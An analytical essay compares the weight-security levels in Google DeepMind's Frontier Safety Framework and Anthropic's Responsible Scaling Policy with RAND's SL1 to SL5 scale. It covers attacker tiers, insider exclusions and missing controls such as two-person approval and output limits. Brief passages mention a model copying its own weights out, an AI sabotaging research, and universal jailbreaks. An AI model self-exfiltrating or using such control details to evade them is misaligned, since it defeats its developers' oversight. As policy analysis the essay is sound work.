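Google added harmful manipulation in version 3.0. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to cause severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google again recommended SL2, reasoning that such harm develops slowly and that social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. It called its assessment exploratory.

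A news article on version 3.0, *DeepMind AI safety report explores the perils of “misaligned” AI* (2025), doubted the reliance on social defences, saying it "might assume too much of people". Google named no particular defences, so their effectiveness is hard to test. Slow harm does give governments and the public more time to notice a manipulation campaign and respond, but the developer still has no way to switch off a stolen copy.

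For both cyberattacks and manipulation, Google weighed the harm from theft against the cost of security, but it did not estimate how much more SL3 would cost than SL2 or how much harm SL3 would prevent. A reader who thinks defenders will adapt slowly could accept every premise Google stated and still recommend SL3.

### Accelerating and automating AI research

The highest levels are for models that speed up AI development itself. Google recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates it and SL4 for one that can automate it, because a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones and so reach the other dangerous capabilities. With full automation, Google warned, this could happen quickly and could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defence against the resulting systems. It therefore recommended "exceptional security" despite the drawbacks for innovation, provided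 the whole field adopts it.

Google chose SL3 for acceleration and SL4 for automation based on how much harm theft could do. It had chosen SL2 for weapons based on how capable the likely thieves are, and that test would give higher levels here. Anyone who steals a model to accelerate AI research needs enough computing power to train its successors, so the thief would have to be a state or a large company. RAND did not design SL3 to stop a state. A level matched to the thieves who would benefit most would therefore be SL4 for acceleration, and SL5 for automation if a state made the theft a top priority. The highest security level in version 1.0 was close to L5, but no later version recommended SL5 for any capability.

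In version 3.0, Google added a reason not to go above SL3 for acceleration. It expected the speed-up to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would get less of the benefit. This is plausible for a thief with no AI laboratory, but a rival developer with its own tools and engineers could rebuild much of the surrounding system and is also among the most likely to want the weights.

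Google also changed the definition of acceleration in ways that affect when SL3 applies. Version 1.0 gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, and version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI progress. Version 3.0 gives no number and refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used" to produce the acceleration, while version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" to do so, which means a model crosses the threshold only after it has sped up the work. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its CCLs and can prepare stronger security when a model reaches an alert threshold, but the framework doesn't require SL3 at that point.

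The RAND scale also fits this risk less well. Google acknowledged that RAND had not designed the framework for AI research risks, but called it the most useful reference available. Google said security measures also protect against a model copying its own weights out of the company. A model that already runs inside the developer's systems has no obvious place in RAND's ranking of attackers, although some of the same measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave, would hinder it.

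A model that crosses several capability thresholds needs the highest security level recommended for any of them, because anyone who steals its weights gets all of its capabilities. A model that accelerates AI research would therefore get SL3 protection for its knowledge of weapons too. The lower recommendations matter most for a model that can help with a weapon or a cyberattack but has not yet sped up AI research.

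### Security Level 2+

In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raised the recommendation for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from SL2 to a new Security Level 2+. The new level, which RAND's scale does not contain, starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. Google listed examples that the level may include:

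- dedicated teams for insider risk, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers
- an active search for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour
- isolated environments, called sandboxes, for processing untrusted input
- a review of training data for signs of tampering

RAND's scale covers only theft, and the last example goes beyond that. In version 3.1, Google expanded its stated aim to include preventing unauthorised modification as well as exfiltration.

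The change fills much of the gap in the argument about weapons. Crime syndicates and insiders are the most likely to steal weights and pass them on, and SL2+ has measures against both. A state could still steal a model and then lose control of its copy, but that would require both the developer's security and the state's to fail.

Google did not revise its reasoning to match the higher level, however. The explanation for the weapons threshold still ends with the point that the people it would help most are unlikely to be OC3 thieves. That was the argument for leaving such thieves out, but SL2+ is designed partly to stop them. The explanations for cyberattacks and manipulation also carried over almost word for word from version 3.0. Because nearly the same text accompanied SL2 in September and SL2+ in April, it explains why the level is not much higher but not why Google chose one over the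 other. The only stated reason for the increase is a line in the change log about protection against "non-state actors and insider threats".

The change received little publicity. Google announced version 3.1 in a short note added to Flynn and colleagues' post from the previous September. The note described earlier tracking of less extreme risks and a fuller account of risk management, but did not mention SL2+.

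It's unclear how much the company had to change. Two of the examples, insider risk teams and advanced red-teaming, resemble measures that the Google DeepMind employee had described as already in place in May 2024. A third, background checks, appears elsewhere in version 3.1 among the "baseline controls" that Google considers sufficient against employees misusing dangerous capabilities. The checks for SL2+ may be stricter or cover different people, but at least part of the new level seems to put into writing what the company was already doing. That still has some value, because a written recommendation is harder to abandon quietly and other developers can adopt it.

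A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). Google had thanked GovAI, among other groups, for input on version 2.0, but the post gives only its author's view. The reviewer thought the higher standard was especially valuable given growing awareness of insider threats at AI companies. The post did not discuss whether SL2 had been too low for weapons, or whether the old argument still made sense alongside the new level. Stein-Perlman's earlier criticism could not have addressed SL2 for weapons either, because version 1.0 gave that capability no level.

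### When Google accepts less than the recommended level

A recommended level is not a strict condition for developing or releasing a model. In version 1.0, Google said it would pause or take other steps if security was not ready. Version 2.0 said only that a response plan "may involve" a pause. From version 3.0 onward, Google left out the pause and listed conditions under which it would accept the risk. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "for example", which left room for other grounds, but version 3.1 removed those words.

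For a model that has crossed a CCL, the security condition can be met in any of three ways:

- The weights have protection at the recommended level.
- Google judges the protection adequate for another reason, for instance because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks.
- Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

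The condition applies to further development as well as release, because someone can steal a model before its release. In version 3.1, Google added that it might find its security adequate based on "mitigations already in place". The company could therefore continue without adding protection after a model crossed the weapons threshold, if it concluded that its existing security was comparable to its rivals'.

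The comparison rests on the idea that extra security does little good if a thief can get the same capability elsewhere. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 76 percent. If one company pays for better security that cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 67 percent.

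If all four cut their risk to 5 percent, though, the chance of at least one theft falls to about 19 percent. The comparison gives none of them a reason to cut its risk first, because each can judge its own protection adequate relative to the other three's. All four can therefore stay below the level that Google recommends for the field. Google could reply that it expects its security to exceed the minimum in practice, but the rule still permits the outcome that the recommendation was meant to prevent.

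A developer would also need to know how well its competitors protect their weights, but companies keep many of those details private. Google doesn't say what evidence it would use. Google could compare published frameworks, though a competitor's actual security may be better or worse than the goals and promises in them.

Google can also adjust its recommended levels. In version 2.0, it said it might do so if a model was not meaningfully different from "widely available models that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.0, it replaced this with a comparison to publicly available models that have weaker security. This drops the condition about harm, so weak security elsewhere is enough to reduce the marginal benefit of strong security at Google, even if those models have already caused harm. A model that anyone can download has no weight security, so once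 such a model reaches a given capability, Google could argue for a much lower level for its own models with that capability.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Neither has a recommended security level, so when a model crosses one of these thresholds but no CCL, Google must either judge for itself what security is adequate or decide that open release is worth the risk.

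Some discretion is hard to avoid. Google acknowledged that its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science is still developing, and a rigid rule could force a company to spend heavily on a model no more dangerous than one already publicly available. But when a company has discretion, it matters who decides and who can check the decision. The GovAI reviewer found that version 3.1 does not specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also criticised the lack of detail about when outside experts would take part and what information they would receive.

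Google did not promise to announce when it accepts security below the recommended level. It aims to inform governments if a model that has reached a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A model whose security Google had judged adequate would presumably not meet that description, so Google could accept the lower level without telling anyone outside the company.

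## Adopting RAND's attackers without its measures

Since version 2.0 of its framework, Google has adopted RAND's goals, which specify the attackers to stop, but has explicitly left out RAND's benchmarks, which list the controls. An outsider therefore can't tell from a level's name which protections are in place, even when Google applies the level it recommends.

### The wording in versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1

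In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google said its references to RAND's levels meant "the security principles in their framework, rather than the benchmarks". It expected the concrete measures to change substantially because AI security is still an active area of research. A footnote quoted RAND's disclaimer that the benchmarks are not a complete standard. Google's recommendations still cited RAND's levels, such as controls "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for weapons.

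In version 3.0, seven months later, Google moved the distinction into a footnote and changed "security principles" to "security goals and principles". It also dropped RAND's name from the recommended levels, so the tables list only "Security level 2", with no sign that Google has left out RAND's measures. But Google also began to describe what each level might involve. For level 2, it listed broad categories such as authentication, physical security and secure storage of models. In version 3.1, Google kept the footnote word for word and replaced level 2 with SL2+, which has more specific examples.

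Google has not explained what it means by "principles", and RAND's report does not list principles for each level. The report does have short summaries of what matters most, and for SL3 RAND stresses reducing access and the number of places where an attack could start. If Google means these summaries, it has adopted more than RAND's description of the attacker, but otherwise "goals and principles" means little more than "goals".

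Google quoted RAND's disclaimer accurately but drew a broader conclusion from it than it supports. RAND described its benchmarks as closer to the prescriptive approach than to the flexible one. It wanted to connect goals to measures because otherwise organisations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. RAND gave security teams room to depart from individual measures, but it did not suggest that a company could use the levels without the lists of measures.

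### What a goal leaves to the developer's judgement

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Kestrel promises SL3, and an inspector checks that promise against RAND's benchmark. Under the benchmark, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Critical security updates should reach staff devices within two days and production systems within seven. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. The inspector can count the accounts that can copy the weights, read the update logs and try to make a change without a second person's approval.

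The goal of SL3 is a system that can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders, which a developer cannot confirm from logs. The most direct test is to hire people to attack the system, but a few failed attacks prove little. If each attack had a 20 percent chance of success, three independent attempts would all fail about half the time. The developer would need 14 failures in a row to rule out a 20 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence. At RAND's upper limit of $1 million for an OC3 operation, 14 attempts would cost $14 million. At the upper limit for OC5, they would cost $14 billion.

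At SL3, RAND wants testers to receive employee credentials and the system's source code, which saves them months of work. But no company can test itself against a thousand-person operation by a state. At the higher levels, a developer therefore has to judge its security mostly by its controls. RAND's experts also disagreed most at these levels about which controls are enough.

In version 3.1, Google describes how it checks its security in one sentence, which says that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, and "other kinds of assessments". Google doesn't specify who does the testing, which attackers they imitate or what result would show that a system has reached a given level. It is stricter about deployment, where it prepares a safety case when a model reaches a CCL. This is a structured argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable,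 and an internal body reviews it before release. Google describes no safety case for the security of the weights.

### SL2+ compared with RAND's SL3 benchmark

Google's SL2+ shows how hard it is to define levels by attackers alone. Google aims the additional measures in SL2+ at largely the same attackers as RAND's OC3 tier, yet treats it as a lower level than SL3. The two levels must therefore differ in how reliably they stop these attackers or in the measures they use. RAND's SL3 can likely stop them, whereas Google says only that SL2+ addresses the risks from them. Google explains what its own level 3 adds by listing further measures.

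The table compares Google's examples for SL2+ with ten of the measures in RAND's longer SL3 benchmark.

| RAND's SL3 benchmark | Closest SL2+ example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threat programme | Dedicated insider risk teams | Matches |
| Frequent checks for signs of a break-in | Active search for intruders | Matches |
| Background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access | Background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access | Partly matches |
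| Elite external red team with substantial funding, access to code and employee credentials | Red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers | Partly matches |
| A separate component that detects and blocks hostile inputs | Sandboxes for processing untrusted input | Partly matches |
| Use of the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult | None | Absent |
| Approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code | None | Absent |
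| Limits of 20 to 100 people, depending on the type of access | None | Absent |
| Honeypots, which are decoys that alert the security team when someone touches them | None | Absent |
| Two independent security layers | None | Absent |

Two of Google's examples don't appear in the table. Round-the-clock response adds nothing to the baseline because RAND's SL2 benchmark already requires a qualified team on call at all hours. Reviewing training data for tampering has no counterpart in RAND's benchmarks because RAND considered only theft.

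Some measures only partly match RAND's. Google limits background checks to staff with sensitive access and doesn't say how often it repeats them. Its red-teaming could be as demanding as RAND's, since the attackers it imitates include advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for long periods and often work for states. But Google doesn't say that the testers come from outside the company. Sandboxes and input filters both protect against hostile input, but a sandbox limits the damage from attacks that a filter fails to recognise.

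"Absent" means only that Google did not name the measure among its examples. Google introduced them with "may include, for example", so they are not a full list of its security measures. In 2024, a Google DeepMind employee said that the first framework left out many measures because the company already had them. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google calls for "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which resembles RAND's rule on interfaces, and describes its general approach to AI security as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. RAND's requirement is stricter because each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. Testers examine each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND counts the whole system as having failed.

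The absent measures are not equally important. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought honeypots were ineffective, so a company without them has plausible reasons. The restrictions on access are much harder to do without. RAND wanted to prevent even authorised researchers from reading the weights directly, and suggested three ways for them to work:

- They could use approved functions that accept text and return text.
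- They could run any code they like on a server that lets out only a tiny fraction of the weights each year.
- They could work freely on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device.

An insider risk team might notice a disgruntled engineer. An interface that resists copying also hinders an engineer nobody suspects, or an intruder who has taken over their account.

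Google describes each of its higher levels in one line. Level 3 may include the SL2+ measures, plus others that prevent anyone from gaining access alone, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. These aims match RAND's two-person approval and copy-resistant interfaces, and partly match its dedicated machines for the weights. Google does not mention honeypots, an external red team or independent layers at this level either.

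For level 4, Google adds isolation of the weights, better data centre security, further hardening and fewer openings for an attack. RAND's SL4 benchmark has counterparts to all of these, but it also lists confidential computing, four independent security layers and a security team with the power to overrule the rest of the business, none of which Google mentions. RAND is also more specific where the two match. Its description of isolation includes a physical limit on output, such as 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections. Google's "isolate" could mean that or just a separate server.

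### Reasons to leave the measures out

Google's stated reason, that security measures will change, is a good one. RAND gave the example of a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model. If a later model had the same abilities but took up only 20 gigabytes, the same limit would let out more than 17 percent of it in a year. A company that had promised the 400-kilobyte limit could keep its promise while its protection became much weaker. RAND warned that limits on output might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

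Companies also differ in size and infrastructure. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. This is sensible for a laboratory with 500 employees, which would need 25 security staff, but a company with 100,000 employees would need 5,000, most of whom would have nothing to do with AI models. The equivalent figure in RAND's SL4 benchmark is only about 100 people. Other measures assume that a company rents computers from a cloud provider, whereas Google runs its own data centres. Google could reasonably say that a list written for the whole industry fits it poorly in places.

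A detailed public list could also help attackers. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, companies should treat details of their weight security as sensitive, so a company that published everything would fall short of SL4. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to keep the location of decoys or the design of a monitoring system secret, but a weaker reason to withhold whether changes to sensitive code need a second person's approval, since an attacker would learn little from that.

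Google is not alone in preferring goals. The EU's Code of Practice also sets a security goal instead of requiring a named RAND level.

### What outsiders lose

The main problem with leaving out the measures is that companies can use the same label for very different protections. One company might aim for SL3 by letting 20 people copy the weights and keeping everyone else behind restricted interfaces. Another might let 2,000 engineers read the weights and rely on monitoring to catch a thief. Both could sincerely describe their security as "generally aligned" with SL3, and an official comparing their frameworks would see the same level in each.

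The problem extends beyond Google and weight security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. The paper found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Companies also tended to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with excellent security and a vague framework would still score badly.

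A vague framework is also harder to enforce. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised two-person approval for every change to sensitive code would break its promise with a single unapproved change. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to be "generally aligned" with a goal. The law therefore gives companies a reason not to add RAND's measures now, but it can't explain why Google originally left them out, because Google did so months before California passed it.

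AI companies may be especially likely to fall short on promises to secure model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited a study of how well AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. The low score may partly reflect secrecy, since outsiders can test for a watermark but can't see how a company stores its weights.

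A company could make a goal easier to check without committing to particular controls. Stelling and colleagues favour pairing each measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign that the protections work. For SL3, the second sign might be that an outside team of ten, with $1 million and six months, fails to reach the weights. One failed attack would be weak evidence, as the earlier calculation shows, but someone outside the company could confirm it. The company could also change its controls between tests.

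### The benchmark as a warning sign

RAND allowed for slightly different ways of reaching the same goal, but warned that a company whose security "consistently falls short" of the benchmark might not stop the attackers the level is meant for. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask what a company does in place of a missing measure, and to doubt that it has reached the level if many are missing.

A substitute also has to protect against the same kind of attack. If Kestrel's developer has no honeypots but searches its network for intruders every day, it has another way to detect a break-in. But stronger locks on the data centre don't make up for letting hundreds of engineers read the weights directly.

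To use the benchmark this way, someone needs to record whether each measure on the list is present, replaced by something else or missing. A developer could show that record to an auditor or regulator in confidence and publish only the conclusion. Google's published examples are too few to reveal a pattern, and Google has not promised to give anyone outside the company the full comparison. GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

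## How Anthropic's security standards correspond to RAND's levels

Anthropic began with security measures in 2023 and moved toward goals a year later, whereas Google adopted RAND's goals without the measures. Anthropic grades its protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a security standard for the weights and a deployment standard for preventing misuse. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic described its summary of the ASL-3 security measures as "based on the forthcoming RAND report". RAND had not yet published even its interim report. Anthropic promised that once RAND's report came out, it would publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented.

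### The promised list

Many of the measures in the 2023 summary also appear in the SL3 benchmark that RAND published eight months later. Anthropic called for storing the weights centrally and having staff use them through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. The summary also included an insider threat programme, controls that require more than one person, honeypots, and a red team with continuing access to designs and code. It included none of RAND's figures, such as the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights.

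In October 2024, more than four months after RAND published its final report, critics comparing Anthropic's old and new policies pointed out that the promised list had never appeared. Anthropic had just replaced the old policy with version 2.0, whose ASL-3 security standard no longer contained the promise. At the same time, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the old policy and acknowledged four shortcomings, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The missing list was not among them, and Anthropic's public log of policy changes has no later entry about it.

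Anthropic did publish two documents that cover some of the same material. When version 2.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic released short, "non-binding" descriptions of 17 security controls it planned for ASL-3. It said many were already in place. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a mostly critical post on the new policy, called the descriptions useful, given that Anthropic had not committed to specific measures. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a selection from more than 100 new controls.

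The first document describes plans and the second is only a selection, so neither is quite the list that Anthropic had promised. They still show more than Google's examples for SL2+. The planned controls include honeypots with fake model weights, as well as research tools that give no direct access to the real ones. By May 2025, an employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Neither document mentions a cap on the number of people with access or two independent security layers, which are both in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

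Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security. In May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent, just above the 5 percent in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Anthropic's figure includes "security-adjacent" work, so it may not be directly comparable with RAND's.

One of Anthropic's new controls, which it described as more experimental than the rest, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. RAND makes such a limit optional at SL3 and requires a physical one at SL4. Anthropic's version was preliminary, and the company expected to lower the limits until a thief who had already broken into its systems would struggle to copy the weights before anyone noticed. It also saw the limits as preparation for a possible move to fully isolated networks, which RAND calls for at SL5.

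### From measures to attackers

Version 2.0 made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive so that Anthropic could adapt its safeguards as it learned more, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The new version kept broad categories, such as access controls, monitoring and audits, but dropped many of the specifics. RAND's report became one of several sources of guidance that Anthropic would align with "where appropriate", alongside general standards such as NIST 800-53.

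Anthropic's description of the attackers became more precise. In 2023, Anthropic described ASL-3 only as protection against non-state attackers, plus "some defense" against state attackers. In version 2.0, it listed the groups that ASL-3 covers and those it excludes. It revised the part about insiders in version 2.2, in May 2025.

Anthropic did not assign RAND tiers to these groups in version 2.2 or in the activation report, so the last column of the table is an interpretation based on RAND's definitions.

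| Attackers | October 2024 | May 2025 | Nearest RAND tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Covered | Covered | OC1 or OC2, depending on skill |
| Criminal hacker groups | Covered | Covered | OC2 or OC3 |
| Organised cybercrime groups | Covered | Covered | OC3 |
| Terrorist organisations | Covered | Covered | OC3 if well resourced, otherwise lower |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered | OC3 |
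| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered | Weaker insiders in OC3 |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Covered | Excluded | Stronger insiders in OC3 |
| Insiders working for a state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded | OC4 or OC5 |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Covered | Covered | Below OC4 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded | OC4 or OC5 |
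| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | Excluded | Excluded | OC4 |

ASL-3 covers some attacks by states but probably no OC4 operations. RAND's tiers describe the effort behind an operation, and a state that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies puts very little effort into each one. A state that puts serious effort into attacking Anthropic in particular falls into the group that ASL-3 excludes.

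Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected its tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. Google also matched security to particular attackers, but it chose a lower level. From October 2024, Anthropic required protection against most of OC3 for a model that helps people with basic technical training make weapons. Four months later, Google recommended SL2, which leaves out OC3, for the same kind of model.

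### Which insiders count

In October 2024, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all insiders compromised by a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined sophistication by access rather than skill. Insiders are "sophisticated" if they have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and "basic" otherwise.

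If Kestrel's developer used the same definitions, a payroll clerk who is an expert hacker would count as a basic insider, so the security standard would cover them. It would not cover an engineer who knows nothing about hacking but can ask for two hours of access to the weights, because that access would make the engineer a sophisticated insider. Yet the engineer is the kind of insider RAND had in mind for OC3.

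Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two capabilities that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, its main worry was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably gets past its safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. For models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it worried mainly that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work, a risk that does not depend on theft.

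The argument about weapons is plausible as a comparison, since anyone can try to jailbreak a public chatbot while few people can reach the weights. But a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. This leak would be harder to repair because Anthropic cannot recall a published file, whereas it aimed to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks. Anthropic wrote in the activation report that stolen weights could give attackers the persistent access central to its threat model.

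A small number of employees does not guarantee a small risk either. In Nevo's example, 50 people have full access and the chief executive is 98 percent sure of each one, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64 percent. If the chief executive were 99.9 percent sure of each, the chance would still be about 5 percent. Anthropic has not published how many employees it had in mind or how likely it thought a leak was, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

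Despite the exclusion, Anthropic had some protection against these employees. Its rule that a second person must approve access to the weights applies directly to them, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But it did not need to show that those defences would work to meet ASL-3.

The activation report's list of exclusions is shorter but may be broader. Version 2.2 excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. The report excludes "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" without giving a number, which might include some criminal groups within RAND's limits for OC3. In its announcement of the new protections, Anthropic called ASL-3 suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", which sounds like more protection than either list allows. For example, an engineer who can request access to the weights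 is excluded as a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition, but usually has no connection to a state.

ASL-3 therefore came close to SL3 in October 2024 and fell between SL2 and SL3 from May 2025. It still covered nearly all of the outside attackers in OC3, but not the insiders best placed to steal the weights. RAND and Anthropic also word the assurance differently. An SL3 system can likely stop the attackers it is meant for, whereas under ASL-3 Anthropic should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts". Anthropic's wording may imply greater confidence, but is less clear about which failures would be allowed.

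### ASL-2 and ASL-4

ASL-2 is the easiest standard to match to a RAND level. Anthropic defined the ASL-2 security standard as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". This closely matches RAND's SL2, whose attackers RAND also describes as opportunistic.

The measures are similar too. RAND's SL2 benchmark has counterparts to Anthropic's ASL-2 requirements for regular security training, external reviews, rewards for reported flaws and strict rules on where staff can store copies of the weights. Anthropic goes further on insiders, whom SL2 leaves out, by requiring a programme that ties each person's access to their job.

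ASL-4 is harder to place because Anthropic never finished defining it. In version 2.0, Anthropic said that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically would probably need a standard that protects against theft by "state-level adversaries". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) named this standard ASL-4 and made it the minimum for such a model. The company also expected to require ASL-4 for models that substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It planned to publish the details later but had not done so when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

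"State-level adversaries" could mean OC4, OC5 or both. Anthropic thought that dramatic acceleration of AI research might need a higher standard than ASL-4, which suggests that ASL-4 was closer to SL4 and that the higher standard could be something like SL5.

The following table places each standard by the attackers it covers. The RAND levels are again an interpretation, not equivalents stated by Anthropic.

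| Security standard | Attackers to stop | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Most opportunistic attackers | SL2 |
| ASL-3, September 2023 | Non-state attackers, with some defence against states | SL3 and part of SL4 |
| ASL-3, October 2024 | Most non-state attackers, including most insiders | SL3 |
| ASL-3, May 2025 | Most non-state attackers, but only insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Between SL2 and SL3 |
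| ASL-4, March 2025 | State-level adversaries | SL4, possibly part of SL5 |

As the table shows, Anthropic changed which attackers ASL-3 covered twice in 20 months while keeping the same name. It is therefore unsafe to treat ASL-3 as another name for RAND's SL3, even though the two numbering systems are similar.

### SL4 in version 3 of the policy

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped using ASLs to define the protections that future models would need. It kept the term for its existing protections but decided that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for more capable models. It wanted developers to argue instead that particular kinds of attacker could not cause catastrophic harm. It then used RAND's label in place of its own for the security of the most dangerous models.

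Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has separate columns for the company's own plans and for its recommendations to the whole industry. SL4 appears twice, both times among the recommendations.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
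| Helping make new kinds with far greater potential for harm | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI and weapons | Ambitious security research, and central records of all critical AI development work | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", plus controls on insiders with the highest access |

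For known kinds of weapons, Anthropic plans to do more than it recommends to others. Its recommendation to others is closer to SL2 than to SL3, because it uses the word "opportunistic", which Anthropic had used for ASL-2 and RAND had used for OC2.

For models that could help develop new kinds of weapons, Anthropic recommends security at about RAND's SL4 but promises only to match or exceed its own ASL-3 standard, which does not cover the targeted state attacks that SL4 is meant to stop. Under its previous policy, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for models with a similar capability. The company said it could not commit to the recommendations on its own because, if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

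Observers disagreed more about how much the change mattered than about what had changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that SL4 became a recommendation to the industry and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but stresses that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protections. This is consistent with the table, since Anthropic had never put ASL-4 into effect. Anthropic gave up a requirement for future models, and that requirement already had an exception. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

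Part of the requirement also still applies under certain conditions. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong safety argument along the lines of its industry recommendations. It would delay development if necessary, but only while it still had a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk. SL4 could therefore influence Anthropic's own decisions, but the company did not promise to reach it in either case.

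Anthropic also committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, in which it says whether it believes a model has crossed one of the thresholds and whether its protections meet the matching recommendation. If a model crossed the threshold for new kinds of weapons, Anthropic would have to discuss how its security compares with a recommendation of about SL4. Google has not promised to announce when it accepts security below its recommended level.

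The recommendation is less definite than a RAND level. Anthropic said the security needed for new kinds of weapons depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system of safety rules. For automated research, it added that developers and states bound by such a system would not need to treat each other as threats. SL4 might be more than necessary if the most capable states all joined, but it might not be enough if one of them stayed out.

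The limits of SL4 are a particular problem for automated AI research. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not make even groups backed by "top-tier states" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 does not cover the operations to which such states give the highest priority, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

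### RAND's warning about SL5

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it explained its change in approach by arguing that the strongest protections in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it quoted RAND's statements that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

The quotation is accurate, but it supports only part of the argument. RAND was writing about SL5, while the highest standard Anthropic had named was ASL-4, which probably corresponds more closely to SL4. RAND did not say that SL4 was impossible, but it judged that confidential computing, an SL4 measure, was not ready for production in mid-2024, so a developer might have had trouble reaching SL4 too.

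RAND's statement was also nearly two years old when Anthropic quoted it. The later draft by Thiergart and colleagues still treated SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029, so RAND's general point still held. But overcoming the obstacles RAND described mainly requires new technology and government help. A competitor's promise to reach SL5 would not remove those obstacles, although several companies asking chip makers for the same protections might get them sooner than one company could.

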